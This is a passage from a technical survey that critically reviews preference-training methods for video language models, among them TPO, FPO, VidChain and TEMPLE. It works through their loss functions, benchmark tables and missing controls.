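Li and colleagues set $\beta=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.5$ for LongVA-7B, a model built for long videos, and $\beta=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$ for LLaVA-Video-7B, a stronger model of the same size. They trained the language model and the connecting network for one pass over the data and froze the vision encoder. Each run took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs.

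The added SFT term counteracts likelihood displacement. In the two cases from the first section, the chosen and rejected responses have log-ratios of +2 and −3 in one, and −4 and −9 in the other. At $\beta=0.3$, both cases have a margin of 1.5 and a DPO loss of 0.20. But the chosen response's log-probability is 6 lower in the second case, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the SFT term makes the total loss 3.0 higher than in the first.

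This calculation follows the printed formula, which sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. *LongVPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later method for long videos, uses a similar term but divides it by the length of the response. For a 60-token answer, that would shrink the difference from 3.0 to 0.05. Anyone reusing TPO's value of $\alpha$ needs to know which version the code contains.

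### LongVA with and without the rejected answers

Li and colleagues ran SFT on the same chosen answers, a control that most early work on DPO for video left out. A second SFT run used target answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from captions of the same videos. They also tested a public version of LongVA trained with the LLaVA-Hound method. The Video-MME scores below are for videos without subtitles.

| Accuracy (%), Li and colleagues | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME | Short | Medium | Long |
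|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVA-7B | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 50.4 | 46.2 |
| SFT on TPO's chosen answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 52.4 | 46.8 |
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 53.1 | 59.9 | 54.2 | 63.7 | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-Hound method | 52.8 | 59.1 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 52.4 | 46.1 |
| TPO | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 63.1 | 54.8 | 47.4 |

TPO has the highest overall score on all three benchmarks, with gains over LongVA of 2.9, 2.9 and 2.5 points. (The paper's text gives 3.1 for MLVU, which doesn't match its table.) SFT on the chosen answers accounts for about half of the gain on LongVideoBench and Video-MME, and for almost none of it on MLVU. The rejected answers therefore seem to add between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

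TPO's advantage is smaller over the better of the two SFT runs, which trained on GPT-4o-mini's caption-based answers instead of the model's own answers from the relevant frames. TPO beats that run by 1.1, 1.8 and 0.9 points on the three benchmarks. A score near 55% on a test the size of Video-MME has a standard error of about one point, so the lead there could be chance. The uncertainty in the difference may be smaller because the models answer the same questions, but Li and colleagues report a single score per model and no repeated training runs. TPO's first place on all three benchmarks is more convincing than its lead on Video-MME alone.

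TPO is aimed at long videos, yet on Video-MME it gains only 1.2 points on them, compared with 4.4 on medium videos and 2.0 on short ones. With subtitles, the gain on long videos falls to 0.3 points, and TPO only ties with the SFT run trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers. On short videos, that run beats TPO without subtitles, and SFT on the chosen answers beats it with subtitles, at 67.7% against 66.6%. Li and colleagues say they expected this because TPO concentrates on long videos, but that explanation fits poorly with the small gain on them.

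The comparison with LLaVA-Hound is less controlled. LLaVA-Hound used 17,000 pairs about other videos, so the gap of 1.4 to 2.6 points between it and TPO may come from the videos, the questions or the SFT term as well as from the rejected answers. LLaVA-Hound's results are close to those of SFT on TPO's chosen answers. The paper also lacks a run with $\alpha$ set to zero, which would show how well DPO works on TPO's pairs without the SFT term.

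### Data size and the mix of rejected answers

Li and colleagues varied the number of pairs, and then kept the number at 10,000 and used only one kind of pair.

| Training pairs for LongVA | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| 2,000, both kinds | 52.5 | 57.8 | 52.8 |
| 5,000, both kinds | 53.7 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 10,000, localised only | 53.5 | 58.7 | 54.0 |
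| 10,000, comprehensive only | 53.4 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 10,000, both kinds | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Scores rise with the number of pairs, although with 2,000 pairs the MLVU score is a point lower than that of the model before TPO. Training on more pairs also meant more updates. At the batch size of 64 given in the paper's appendix, one pass over 2,000 pairs takes about 31 updates, and one pass over 10,000 takes about 156. Several passes over the small set would have shown how much of the improvement came from new pairs and how much from extra updates.

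Training on either kind of pair alone gives most of the mixture's gain on LongVideoBench and about half of it on Video-MME. On MLVU, neither kind alone improves on the untrained model, but the mixture adds 2.9 points, and even 5,000 mixed pairs beat 10,000 of either kind. Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds complement each other, which is plausible because MLVU includes some tasks that depend on one detail and others that require the whole video. But since neither kind helps on MLVU alone, a second training run might not reproduce the mixture's gain there.

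Temporal Preference Optimization also varies the number of frames at test time. On MLVU, LongVA does worse with 128 frames than with 64, while the TPO model keeps improving. TPO seems to make the extra frames useful rather than distracting. The main results for the TPO model use up to 128 frames. If LongVA's MLVU score also comes from 128 frames, part of the 2.9-point gain comes from reversing a loss that a user could have avoided by sampling fewer frames.

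### LLaVA-Video, and tests by other groups

Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B differently. They took 10,000 questions from the model's SFT data, made rejected answers only from incomplete videos, and used a learning rate less than a tenth of LongVA's. They report gains from 58.2% to 60.1% on LongVideoBench, from 70.8% to 71.1% on MLVU, and from 63.3% to 65.6% on Video-MME, and describe the result as the strongest model of its size on Video-MME at the time.

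Two groups with rival methods later tested the TPO version of LLaVA-Video. Kulkarni and Fazli ran it and the original with at most 32 frames. Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, ran the original with 64 frames but don't say how many they used for the TPO version. Each table cell gives the original model's score, then the TPO model's.

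| Accuracy (%) of LLaVA-Video, before and after TPO | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME | TempCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 58.2 → 60.1 | 70.8 → 71.1 | 63.3 → 65.6 | not reported |
| Kulkarni and Fazli | 58.2 → 58.3 | 66.5 → 66.3 | 62.4 → 62.4 | 66.4 → 66.6 |
| Sarkar and Etemad | 60.1 → 60.1 | 68.6 → 68.7 | 64.0 → 65.6 | 66.0 → 66.1 |

The gain almost disappears in these tests, except on Video-MME in the last row. The TPO figure there is identical to the one Li and colleagues published, as is the TPO figure for LongVideoBench, so Sarkar and Etemad may have copied both.

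The disagreement probably comes from the starting score. Li and colleagues appear to have used LLaVA-Video's published results as the baseline. When Sarkar and Etemad ran the original model with 128 frames, the limit that Li and colleagues used for LongVideoBench, it scored 60.3% without preference training, slightly above the TPO model's 60.1%. Kulkarni and Fazli's 32-frame limit may hide a benefit that depends on long inputs, and both they and Sarkar and Etemad had a reason to want TPO to look weak. Even so, the evidence for TPO on LLaVA-Video is poor. The LongVA experiment is stronger evidence because it includes an SFT control.

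Kulkarni and Fazli also trained four other models with TPO's pairs and tested each on seven benchmarks. Of the 28 scores, 23 went up and 5 went down, whereas with the LLaVA-Hound pairs 5 went up and 23 went down. Most gains were between one and two points. The largest was 5.2 points, for InternVL2.5 on LongVideoBench, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 1.5 points on the same benchmark. Their SFT runs used the chosen answers from their own method, so nobody knows how fine-tuning these four models on TPO's chosen answers alone would have changed their scores.

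### Evidence on temporal grounding

None of the three main benchmarks tests whether a model can state when something happens, a skill the next section covers. Higher scores on general questions are only indirect evidence for the paper's claim that TPO makes a model base its answers on the right moments.

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures retrieval from a long input more directly, because the evidence is in one known place. Li and colleagues inserted images into a three-hour video and asked the five image questions from the original LongVA work. The TPO model found the answers more reliably than LongVA. But five questions are very few, and an image unrelated to the surrounding footage probably stands out more than a brief event within a continuous scene.

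Kulkarni and Fazli provide more direct evidence. Training on TPO's pairs raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on the temporal questions in Video-MME from 35.0% to 47.5%, a larger gain than from any other training set in the comparison, including their own. Its scores on spatial, action and object questions changed by 1.5 points or less. But part of the temporal gain is not specific to TPO, since the LLaVA-Hound pairs added 7.2 points on the same questions and a set of pairs solely about spatial relations added 5.1. Qwen2.5-VL seems to improve on these questions with almost any preference training, and TPO's pairs added roughly five points more than the LLaVA-Hound pairs.

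The localised pairs may teach a model to always supply an answer, even when the video doesn't contain one. When the model has to answer without the relevant segment, it can correctly reply that the footage doesn't show what was asked, but TPO makes that reply the rejected response. Rejecting it is right when the input is the whole video, which includes the segment. In one of the paper's examples, LongVA answered that a video gave no figure for a rise in sales near some scent dispensers, while the TPO model found the 29% on screen.

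Kulkarni and Fazli's results suggest that Qwen2.5-VL did not. They had GPT-4o write unanswerable questions about 100 videos and checked how often the model declined to answer. For questions about time, the refusal rate rose from 35.2% to 48.2% after training on TPO's pairs, compared with 36.5% after training on LLaVA-Hound's. For spatial questions, TPO raised it by only 2.9 points. GPT-4o also graded the replies, and 100 videos is a small sample, but the effect is large and concentrated in questions about time, as expected from TPO's design.

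TPO does not seem to teach a model to follow motion or order within a short clip. LLaVA-Video's score on TempCompass hardly changed in the tests above. On TVBench, whose tasks include movement direction and scene changes, Sarkar and Etemad measured 51.0% before TPO and 51.1% after. This is unsurprising, since TPO removes footage from the input but never rearranges it.

### A reference model that can't handle the whole video

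*LongVPO* criticises TPO for assuming that proprietary models can write and filter the training data without viewing the full video, and that the reference model can reliably score both responses with the long video as input. If the starting model can only handle short clips, its scores are unreliable, which gives DPO a bad baseline. Huang, Li and colleagues tested such a model by padding a short video with blank frames, and found that accuracy dropped most when the real frames were near the middle.

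Their solution starts with artificial long videos. They join unrelated short clips together, ask a question about one of them, the anchor, and take the chosen answer from the anchor and the rejected answer from the other clips. This is TPO's localised pair with a known boundary around the evidence. The model in training receives the whole sequence, but the reference model receives only the anchor:

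$$\rho(y\mid x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_{\mathrm{anchor}})}$$

Both responses have the same anchor, so the factor $Z(x)$ cancels as in ordinary DPO. But the log-ratios no longer start at zero. If surrounding the anchor with unrelated clips lowers the probability the model gives the right answer, that answer's log-ratio starts negative, and training pushes it back up.

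The substitution is safe only if the anchor contains all the evidence. Huang, Li and colleagues make this more likely by replacing clips that look too much like the anchor. In real long videos, however, an answer may depend on several scenes, so they add a second stage on real videos. This stage uses the model from the first stage as the reference and the ordinary DPO loss instead of the anchored one. Its rejected answers come from only some of the relevant scenes or from irrelevant ones, much as in TPO.

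## Preferences over timestamps: factorized preference optimisation and VidChain

TPO does not train a model on stated times, which temporal video grounding and dense video captioning both require. In temporal video grounding, the model receives a video and a description such as "the man pours the milk", and has to give only the event's start and end times. In dense video captioning, the model must find every event in the video, time it and describe it.

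Two methods apply preference training to answers that contain timestamps. *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced factorized preference optimisation (FPO), which changes the loss to include a probability for each time interval. *VidChain* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) left times as ordinary text and used the task's own metrics to decide which of two answers is better.

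### Scoring an interval

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the length of the overlap between the predicted and the true interval divided by the length of time the two cover together. With a true interval from $s$ to $e$ and a predicted one from $\hat s$ to $\hat e$, *TAR* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for grounding, gives it as

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \min(e,\hat e)-\max(s,\hat s)\big)}{\max(e,\hat e)-\min(s,\hat s)}$$

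Suppose the model predicts that an event lasts from 10 to 20 seconds, and it actually lasts from 12 to 24. The intervals overlap from 12 to 20, which is 8 seconds, and together they cover 10 to 24, which is 14 seconds. The IoU is $8/14\approx0.57$.

Benchmarks report the mean IoU over all queries (mIoU) and the share of queries whose prediction reaches an IoU threshold, such as 0.5 for R@0.5. The example is correct at R@0.5 but wrong at R@0.7. The same timing error lowers IoU much more on short events. A prediction that is two seconds late scores 0.33 on a four-second event and 0.94 on a one-minute event. IoU is also zero for every prediction that misses the event entirely, whether by one second or by an hour.

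For dense captioning, SODA_c matches predicted events to reference events in order, choosing the matches that give the best combination of time overlap and text similarity. It penalises surplus or missing captions. Text similarity is measured with METEOR, which is also used as a separate score for captions whose intervals overlap enough with the reference.

DPO on written times has no such scale. A language model processes "from 12 to 24 seconds" as a string of tokens. The loss depends only on which answer was preferred, so if the correct start is 12 seconds, nothing in it makes 13 a smaller error than 92. Ordinary DPO may therefore be too coarse for times.

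### FPO: a probability for an interval

Zeng and colleagues designed FPO for their own model, D²VLM, which has 3.8 billion parameters and does not write times as numerals. It uses a special evidence token to stand for an event:

1. The model generates one evidence token for each relevant event, then a marker that ends the grounding stage.
2. The system compares each evidence token's vector with the vector of every frame, sampled at one per second. Frames with at least 60% of the highest similarity make up the interval.
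3. It averages the vectors of those frames and adds the result to the evidence token, so that the text that follows can draw on what the frames show.
4. The model writes its answer, with another evidence token wherever a time belongs. The system converts these tokens into timestamps.

SFT comes first. It trains the text, the frame similarities and the agreement between the evidence tokens of the two stages.

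The similarities, which lie between 0 and 1, also give a probability to any interval. FPO treats the similarity $\mathrm{sim}_t$ as the probability that frame $t$ belongs to the event, and multiplies across the whole video:

$$p_g([s,e])=\prod_{t\in[s,e]}\mathrm{sim}_t\ \prod_{t\notin[s,e]}(1-\mathrm{sim}_t)$$

If six frames have similarities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the interval covering frames 2 to 4 has a probability of about 0.33. Shifting the interval one frame later reduces this to 0.02, and shifting it two frames later to 0.0003. The probability falls as the timing error grows, which isn't guaranteed when timestamps are written as number tokens.

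The log-probability of a response $y$ is then the usual sum over its tokens plus one term for each evidence token, and the loss compares the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\sum_k\log p_g([s_k,e_k])$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

If the two responses differ in a single interval, the frames that both versions include or both exclude cancel out. The grounding term for that event therefore depends only on the frames where the two versions disagree, and a ten-second error involves more of these frames than a one-second error.

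As printed, the loss has no $\beta$ and no reference model, so FPO differs from DPO by more than an extra term. DPO measures both responses against the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of zero. FPO compares their raw probabilities, and a rejected answer that leaves out an event may well start out more probable than the preferred one because it is shorter. Nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point either.

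### Corrupting time and text separately

The chosen responses come from E.T. Instruct 164K, an existing set of videos with timed answers, which Zeng and colleagues also used for SFT. To make a rejected response, a program picks one type of error at random and applies it to one or more events. For a timing error, it shifts an interval, adds or deletes an event, or merges several events into one. For a text error, it inserts a false detail written by a Qwen language model or copies the previous event's description. If the chosen answer says someone dices a mango at 120–128 seconds, one rejected version might move the interval to 90–98 seconds and another might change the mango to an onion.

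Zeng and colleagues prefer this to TPO's method of answering from incomplete footage, because they know what is wrong with each rejected answer and need no filter to check that it is worse. But a program's errors may not resemble the model's own. A repeated sentence is also easy to spot without the video, so the model can learn the shortcut that input-side contrast is meant to prevent. A shifted interval is much harder to spot without the video.

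The main results are on E.T. Bench, a collection of timed video tasks. F1 penalises both missed events and false detections. E.T.Chat uses the same base language model as D²VLM.

| Zeng and colleagues | Grounding F1 | Dense captioning F1 | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.T.Chat-3.8B | 33.5 | 31.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.3 | 32.2 | 18.2 |
| D²VLM without FPO | 39.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
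| D²VLM with FPO | 42.3 | 37.5 | 21.8 |

On Charades-STA, a dataset of short indoor videos, D²VLM with FPO reached 50.3% for R@0.5 and 26.0% for R@0.7, compared with 45.9% and 20.0% for E.T.Chat.

FPO improves timing by more than two points and wording by 0.6, as one would expect from its design. About two thirds of D²VLM's lead over E.T.Chat in grounding came before any preference training. The paper has no run with ordinary DPO on the same pairs or with further SFT on the chosen answers, so the 2.8-point gain could come from the interval probability, the corrupted answers, or more training on good answers.

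The cut-off for selecting frames has an effect of similar size. With FPO, grounding F1 is 42.3 at a cut-off of 60%, 40.9 at 40% and 39.7 at 80%. Zeng and colleagues report these runs only for the model with FPO, so 60% may suit that model better than the one without FPO.

### VidChain: the metric picks the winner

VidChain starts by splitting dense captioning into steps. The model outputs the number of events in the video, then their times, then their descriptions. In a second version, the descriptions come before the times. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two models, VTimeLLM and VideoLLaMA2, on conversations in both orders, along with ordinary grounding and captioning examples. The models write times as numbers from 00 to 99, which mark positions as fractions of the video's length.

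For preference training, the fine-tuned model generates three answers to each step after the first, with the correct answers to the earlier steps in its prompt. A program scores the answers against the human annotations and forms pairs in which the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one. In principle each step has its own metric, such as IoU for times, but Lee and colleagues used SODA for all of them. The loss is ordinary DPO, except that it skips pairs whose scores differ by less than a threshold $\gamma$, usually 10 points on a scale of 100. The main experiments used between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs, depending on the model and the dataset.

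This removes the need for an AI judge, and the rejected answers are the model's own mistakes, but it requires annotated videos. SODA also scores timing and wording together, so when a step involves both, an answer with worse times can win because its captions are better.

Lee and colleagues tested several versions of the training on ActivityNet Captions, whose videos last about two minutes and contain 3.7 events on average. All the models in the table start from the same fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2.

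| Lee and colleagues | SODA_c | METEOR | R@0.3 (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.7 | 8.5 | 60.2 | 41.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 7.7 | 8.6 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO on the last step only | 8.3 | 8.6 | 61.6 | 42.8 |
| DPO on every sampled step | 8.6 | 8.8 | 62.4 | 43.4 |
| The same, with the threshold | 8.8 | 8.8 | 63.3 | 44.1 |

Unlike the FPO paper, the VidChain paper includes the SFT control, and the result favours DPO. SFT on the chosen answers left SODA_c unchanged, while DPO, which also uses the rejected answers, raised it by 1.1 points. The control is a little weak because the middle one of three answers can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so SFT partly imitates mediocre answers. The paper has no SFT control for grounding.

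The gain is also largest on the metric used to select the pairs. On METEOR, DPO beats the SFT run by only 0.2 points. With VTimeLLM, preference training in one of the two orders raised SODA_c but lowered METEOR to 7.1, from either 7.4 or 7.6 (two of the paper's tables label the two orders differently). Some of the improvement is probably a better fit to SODA rather than better captions.

Preference training accounts for a small part of VidChain's improvement in grounding. SFT on the step-by-step data raised VideoLLaMA2's mIoU from 33.9% to 42.0%, about the same as SFT on grounding data alone, and preference training added 2.1 points. The full 2.1 points depend on setting the threshold $\gamma$ to 10. At 5, 7.5, 12.5 or 15, mIoU was between 42.6% and 43.0%, below the 43.4% reached with no threshold. SODA_c stayed between 8.8 and 9.0 throughout, so the benefit for dense captioning is more dependable.

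A threshold uses the size of the metric gap only to decide whether to keep a pair. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to caption limb movements, giving worse errors more weight in the loss and requiring a larger margin for them. Their method outscored DPO by 2.0 to 3.4 points on their own accuracy measure. The same idea would suit timestamps, since IoU already measures the size of the error, but they did not test it on timestamps.

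### Are text tokens too coarse for times?

FPO changes the objective, while VidChain changes the source of the preference, so the two could be combined. For example, FPO could train on pairs selected by a metric. Ordinary DPO could also train on FPO's corrupted timestamps, written out as text, and comparing the results with FPO's would show what the interval probability adds.

Existing scores can't settle it. On YouCook2, a set of cooking videos, VidChain reports a SODA_c of 4.8 and D²VLM 3.2, but Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on YouCook2 and Zeng and colleagues did not. (Zeng and colleagues also describe FPO as the first preference learning with explicit temporal grounding, although VidChain had already ranked answers by their stated times in January 2025.)

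Neither paper shows that ordinary DPO on text tokens is too coarse. The FPO paper never tests ordinary DPO, and in VidChain, DPO on the last step alone, with written times and no threshold, improved grounding by 0.9 points. Pairs of good and bad intervals can apparently teach a model something about distance in time even though the loss doesn't measure it.

VidChain's frame sampling was also coarser than its timestamps. On a two-minute video, the scale from 00 to 99 has steps of 1.2 seconds, but VideoLLaMA2 received only 32 frames, almost four seconds apart. Finer timestamps would not have helped it locate the start of an event.

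The evidence against written times is better for SFT. Before adding FPO, Zeng and colleagues replaced the written times in D²VLM's answers with evidence tokens, and grounding F1 rose from 28.9 to 35.6. *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?* (Jin, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared three output formats on five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the same training videos. A small added network that predicts a probability distribution over time was more accurate than either numerals or special time tokens. But that network was also trained with an IoU-based loss, while the numerals were trained with ordinary next-token prediction, so the advantage may come from the loss rather than the format.

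Reinforcement learning can reward written times by how close they are to the correct ones. *TimeLens* (2025) uses the IoU of the model's stated interval as the reward, and *TimeLens2* (2026) follows SFT with GRPO on eight answers per question, subtracting a point when a program can't parse the output. These rewards reflect how much better an answer with an IoU of 0.57 is than one with 0.40, whereas DPO uses only which answer is preferred. In *DTP-OPSD* (2026), GRPO raised the mIoU of the TimeLens SFT model from 51.9% to 55.4% on a re-annotated Charades-STA, from 49.3% to 53.6% on ActivityNet Captions, and from 57.3% to 66.0% on QVHighlights. For dense captioning, *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026) uses timestamp accuracy and a variant of SODA directly as GRPO rewards, whereas VidChain used SODA to sort answers into pairs. The models and data differ too much from VidChain's to rank GRPO above DPO,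 but the gains suggest that writing times as numerals is not in itself what makes them inaccurate.

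## Event order: TEMPLE and CounterVid

FPO and VidChain need videos in which someone has recorded when each event happens. Event order takes less work to teach, because a program can create a wrong order by rearranging the right one. TEMPLE rearranges written descriptions of a video's scenes and CounterVid rearranges short generated clips, whereas TPO only leaves footage out.

### How TEMPLE makes a rejected summary

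Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPLE*, began by checking how well Qwen2-VL-7B describes videos with several events. In 19 videos, about a quarter of the events in its captions had not happened, and the captions covered only 35% of the events that had. (This is a different group from the one behind TPO. The method first appeared in March 2025 as TEMPO, and Li and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in March 2026.)

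Order can only be taught from videos in which something changes, so most of the work goes into choosing them. Li and colleagues started with 47,112 YouTube videos of one to three minutes. A program found the cuts in each and threw out videos with any shot longer than 16 seconds. It then grouped clips that look alike and kept videos with between 4 and 32 distinct groups, which excludes interviews that cut back and forth between two faces. Only 2,195 videos remained, and the model in training made the pairs from them:

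1. The model captions each clip from two frames, with two frames of the previous clip as context.
2. It receives all the clip captions in order and writes a summary of the whole video. This is the chosen response.
3. A program drops, shuffles or reverses some of the captions.
4. The model writes another summary from the altered captions. This is the rejected response.

TEMPLE's program alters the captions, not the frames, although Li and colleagues describe the method as comparing responses to clean and perturbed video. During DPO, the model receives the original video with both summaries, so TEMPLE, like TPO, contrasts responses rather than videos.

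Because TEMPLE alters captions, its pairs cover the order of scenes but not the direction of movement within a scene. Suppose a woman opens a door in one clip and sits down in the next. Reversing the captions produces a summary in which she sits down and then opens the door. If the frames were reversed instead, she would stand up and then close the door.

The reordered captions may also be recognisable from the text alone. The model wrote each caption with the previous clip in view, so a phrase such as "he then returns to the kitchen" can end up before any mention of the kitchen. A model could learn to avoid such incoherence without using the video.

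### The difficulty factor

A number $r$ controls how much the program changes the captions. For a video with $N$ clips, dropping keeps $\lceil N/r\rceil$ of the captions (the brackets mean rounding up). Shuffling and reversal divide the captions into $\lceil N/r\rceil$ groups and reorder the groups, but keep the order within each group. The table below shows the effect of TEMPLE's four values of $r$ on a video with 16 clips. The last column gives how many of the 120 pairs of clips are in the wrong order after reversal.

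| $r$ | Captions left after dropping | Groups | Order after reversal | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 groups of 2 | 15, 16, 13, 14, … 1, 2 | 112 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 groups of 4 | 13–16, 9–12, 5–8, 1–4 | 96 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 groups of 8 | 9–16, 1–8 | 64 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 group of 16 | 1–16 | 0 |

Li and colleagues treat a high $r$ as a drastic change that is easy to recognise and a low $r$ as a subtle one. This holds for dropping, where $r=8$ leaves two captions and $r=2$ leaves eight. For reversal it seems backwards, since a higher $r$ keeps more of the original order. A model may more easily notice that the two halves of a video have changed places, but reversal at $r=2$ is not subtle, because it moves the last scenes to the start.

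When $r$ is at least as large as the number of clips, the formula gives a single group, so reordering has no effect. If the formula is applied as written, the model then writes both summaries from identical captions, and the preference between them is arbitrary. This case is probably common at $r=16$, because the selection rules allow videos with as few as four distinct scenes. The latest version of the paper keeps the formula and doesn't mention the problem.

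All four levels contain exactly 6,385 pairs, so the program doesn't seem to have discarded such cases. Unless the released code applies a rule that the paper omits, part of the $r=16$ data teaches nothing about order. The rest of the data at that level comes mostly from dropping, which teaches a model to mention more events.

### Vinoground's three scores

The main test of event order in the TEMPLE paper is Vinoground. Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024), in *Vinoground*, collected 500 pairs of real videos, most of them under ten seconds long. The two captions in a pair use the same words in a different order, such as "the man eats then watches TV" and "the man watches TV then eats". About half of the pairs concern the order of actions. The others concern changes in an object (water turning into ice, or ice into water) or in the camera's viewpoint. There are three scores:

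- For the text score, the model receives one video and both captions and picks the caption that fits. It gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both videos.
- For the video score, it receives one caption and both videos, joined into a single video with two seconds of black between them, and picks the segment that fits. Again it has to be right for both captions.
- For the group score, it has to answer all four questions correctly.

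Random guessing earns 25%, 25% and about 6%. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 50% on the text score, and people about 90%.

### Results, with a model's own pairs and with another's

TEMPLE applies DPO first and then SFT on 60,000 ordinary instruction examples. The SFT rows in the table show the same SFT without the DPO stage. Where a TEMPLE row names another model, that model wrote the preference pairs. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings for the text and video scores. The table follows the main results.)

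| Accuracy (%), Li and colleagues | Vinoground text | Vinoground video | Vinoground group | Video-MME | MLVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.0 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 60.4 | 64.5 |
| SFT | 34.6 | 26.6 | 9.6 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| TEMPLE | 37.2 | 29.6 | 12.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| TEMPLE, pairs from Qwen2-VL-2B | 37.4 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6 | 34.6 | 17.6 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| SFT | 42.8 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
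| TEMPLE, pairs from Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.2 | 25.8 | 12.4 | 63.8 | 67.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.6 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| SFT | 42.8 | 24.4 | 10.2 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| TEMPLE, pairs from Qwen2-VL-7B | 45.0 | 24.4 | 10.4 | 64.3 | 67.9 |

On Qwen2-VL-7B, TEMPLE improves on SFT on every benchmark. The gains are largest on Vinoground, as one would hope from training on event order, with all three scores rising by about three points. But three points on Vinoground is 15 pairs of videos, and on Qwen2-VL-2B the text score rises by only 0.6 points over SFT.

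The paper seems to report two separate SFT runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differ by one to two points on each Vinoground score. TEMPLE's gain is only a little larger than that difference. Li and colleagues also point to the temporal perception questions in Video-MME, where accuracy rose from 70.9% to 74.5%. All the percentages they report for these questions are consistent with a set of 55, which would mean the model answered two more correctly.

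The pairs did less for Qwen2.5-VL. Its text score rose, but its video score fell from 34.6% to 25.8%, about the level of random guessing, and its group score fell by five points. SFT alone caused most of the decline. When Li and colleagues applied TEMPLE to Qwen2.5-VL again in a further experiment, the video and group scores were two points or more above those of the SFT run but still well below those of the original model. Qwen2.5-VL therefore handled event order better without the training, but the paper's headline table doesn't show this because it gives only the text score.

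On InternVL2.5 the text score rose by 2.2 points over SFT and nothing else moved much.

Li and colleagues conclude that preference pairs work best for the model that generated them, but the evidence is mixed. Pairs from Qwen2-VL-2B helped the 7B model as much as its own pairs did on Vinoground, though less on MLVU. Pairs from the 7B model, however, lowered the 2B model's Video-MME score from 55.2% to 52.9%, below the 54.6% it reached with SFT alone. This may be because the 7B model's summaries, both chosen and rejected, are unlike anything the 2B model would generate.

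### What the ablations leave open

Li and colleagues put DPO before SFT because they argue that a model should learn to connect video with text before learning to follow varied instructions. Here, "before SFT" means before an additional round of SFT, because at least two of the starting models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, had already been instruction-tuned.

In TEMPLE's ablation with Qwen2-VL-7B, DPO followed by SFT beat the other training orders on Video-MME, MLVU and Vinoground's text score. TEMPLE's explanation may be right, but the order also determines which data the model is trained on last. DPO here uses only long summaries, while the SFT data contains varied instructions, and the three tests use short questions. A model trained last on summaries might do worse on such questions for reasons unrelated to its temporal understanding.

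The easy-to-hard schedule trains on the $r=16$ pairs first, then on $r=8$, 4 and 2. When Li and colleagues trained on one level at a time, the "easier" levels gave better Vinoground scores, and in the staged run the score rose with each stage. But each stage also adds 6,385 pairs, so the extra data could explain the rise. A run on all 25,540 pairs in random order would test the schedule, but the AAAI version doesn't report one.

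The single-level result also fits poorly with the paper's explanation of why the method works, because the level that did best on a test of event order is the one at which the formula often leaves the order unchanged. Training one model with only dropped captions and another with only reordered ones would show which kind of error the model learns from, but Li and colleagues did neither. They also did not fine-tune on the chosen summaries alone. Those summaries are written from clip captions and are probably more complete than what the model would produce in one go, so imitating them could account for some of the gain.

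Li and colleagues compared TEMPLE with TPO and the LLaVA-Hound method, both applied after SFT. On five general benchmarks, TEMPLE raised the SFT model's average by 1.0 points, TPO by 0.7 and LLaVA-Hound by 0.3. Applying TEMPLE, SFT and TPO in that order raised it by 1.5 points, and Li and colleagues call the approaches complementary. They were not complementary on event order, where TEMPLE raised the average of the three Vinoground scores from 23.6% to 26.3% and adding TPO afterwards lowered it to 24.7%.

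### CounterVid: generating the other video

The video can be altered instead of the caption, but a shuffled or reversed video often looks wrong, and a model can learn to spot the damage. *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating both videos in each pair, which show either the same scene with a different action or the same actions in a different order.

1. A program takes a real clip of less than ten seconds and selects the frame that best matches its caption.
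2. Claude 4 Sonnet, a multimodal model made by Anthropic, receives the frame and proposes several different actions that could follow. A second prompt removes those that are implausible or too alike.
3. For each action, an image-editing model turns the frame into a picture of the finished action. Claude compares the two pictures and, if the edit failed, rewrites the instruction, up to five times.
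4. A video generator, Wan2.2, fills in about three seconds of movement between the first frame and the last.

The real clip is not used again. For a pair about actions, the two videos might show someone picking up a phone and the same person closing a laptop. For a pair about order, a program joins several clips from the same scene in one order for the chosen video and in a different order for the rejected one.

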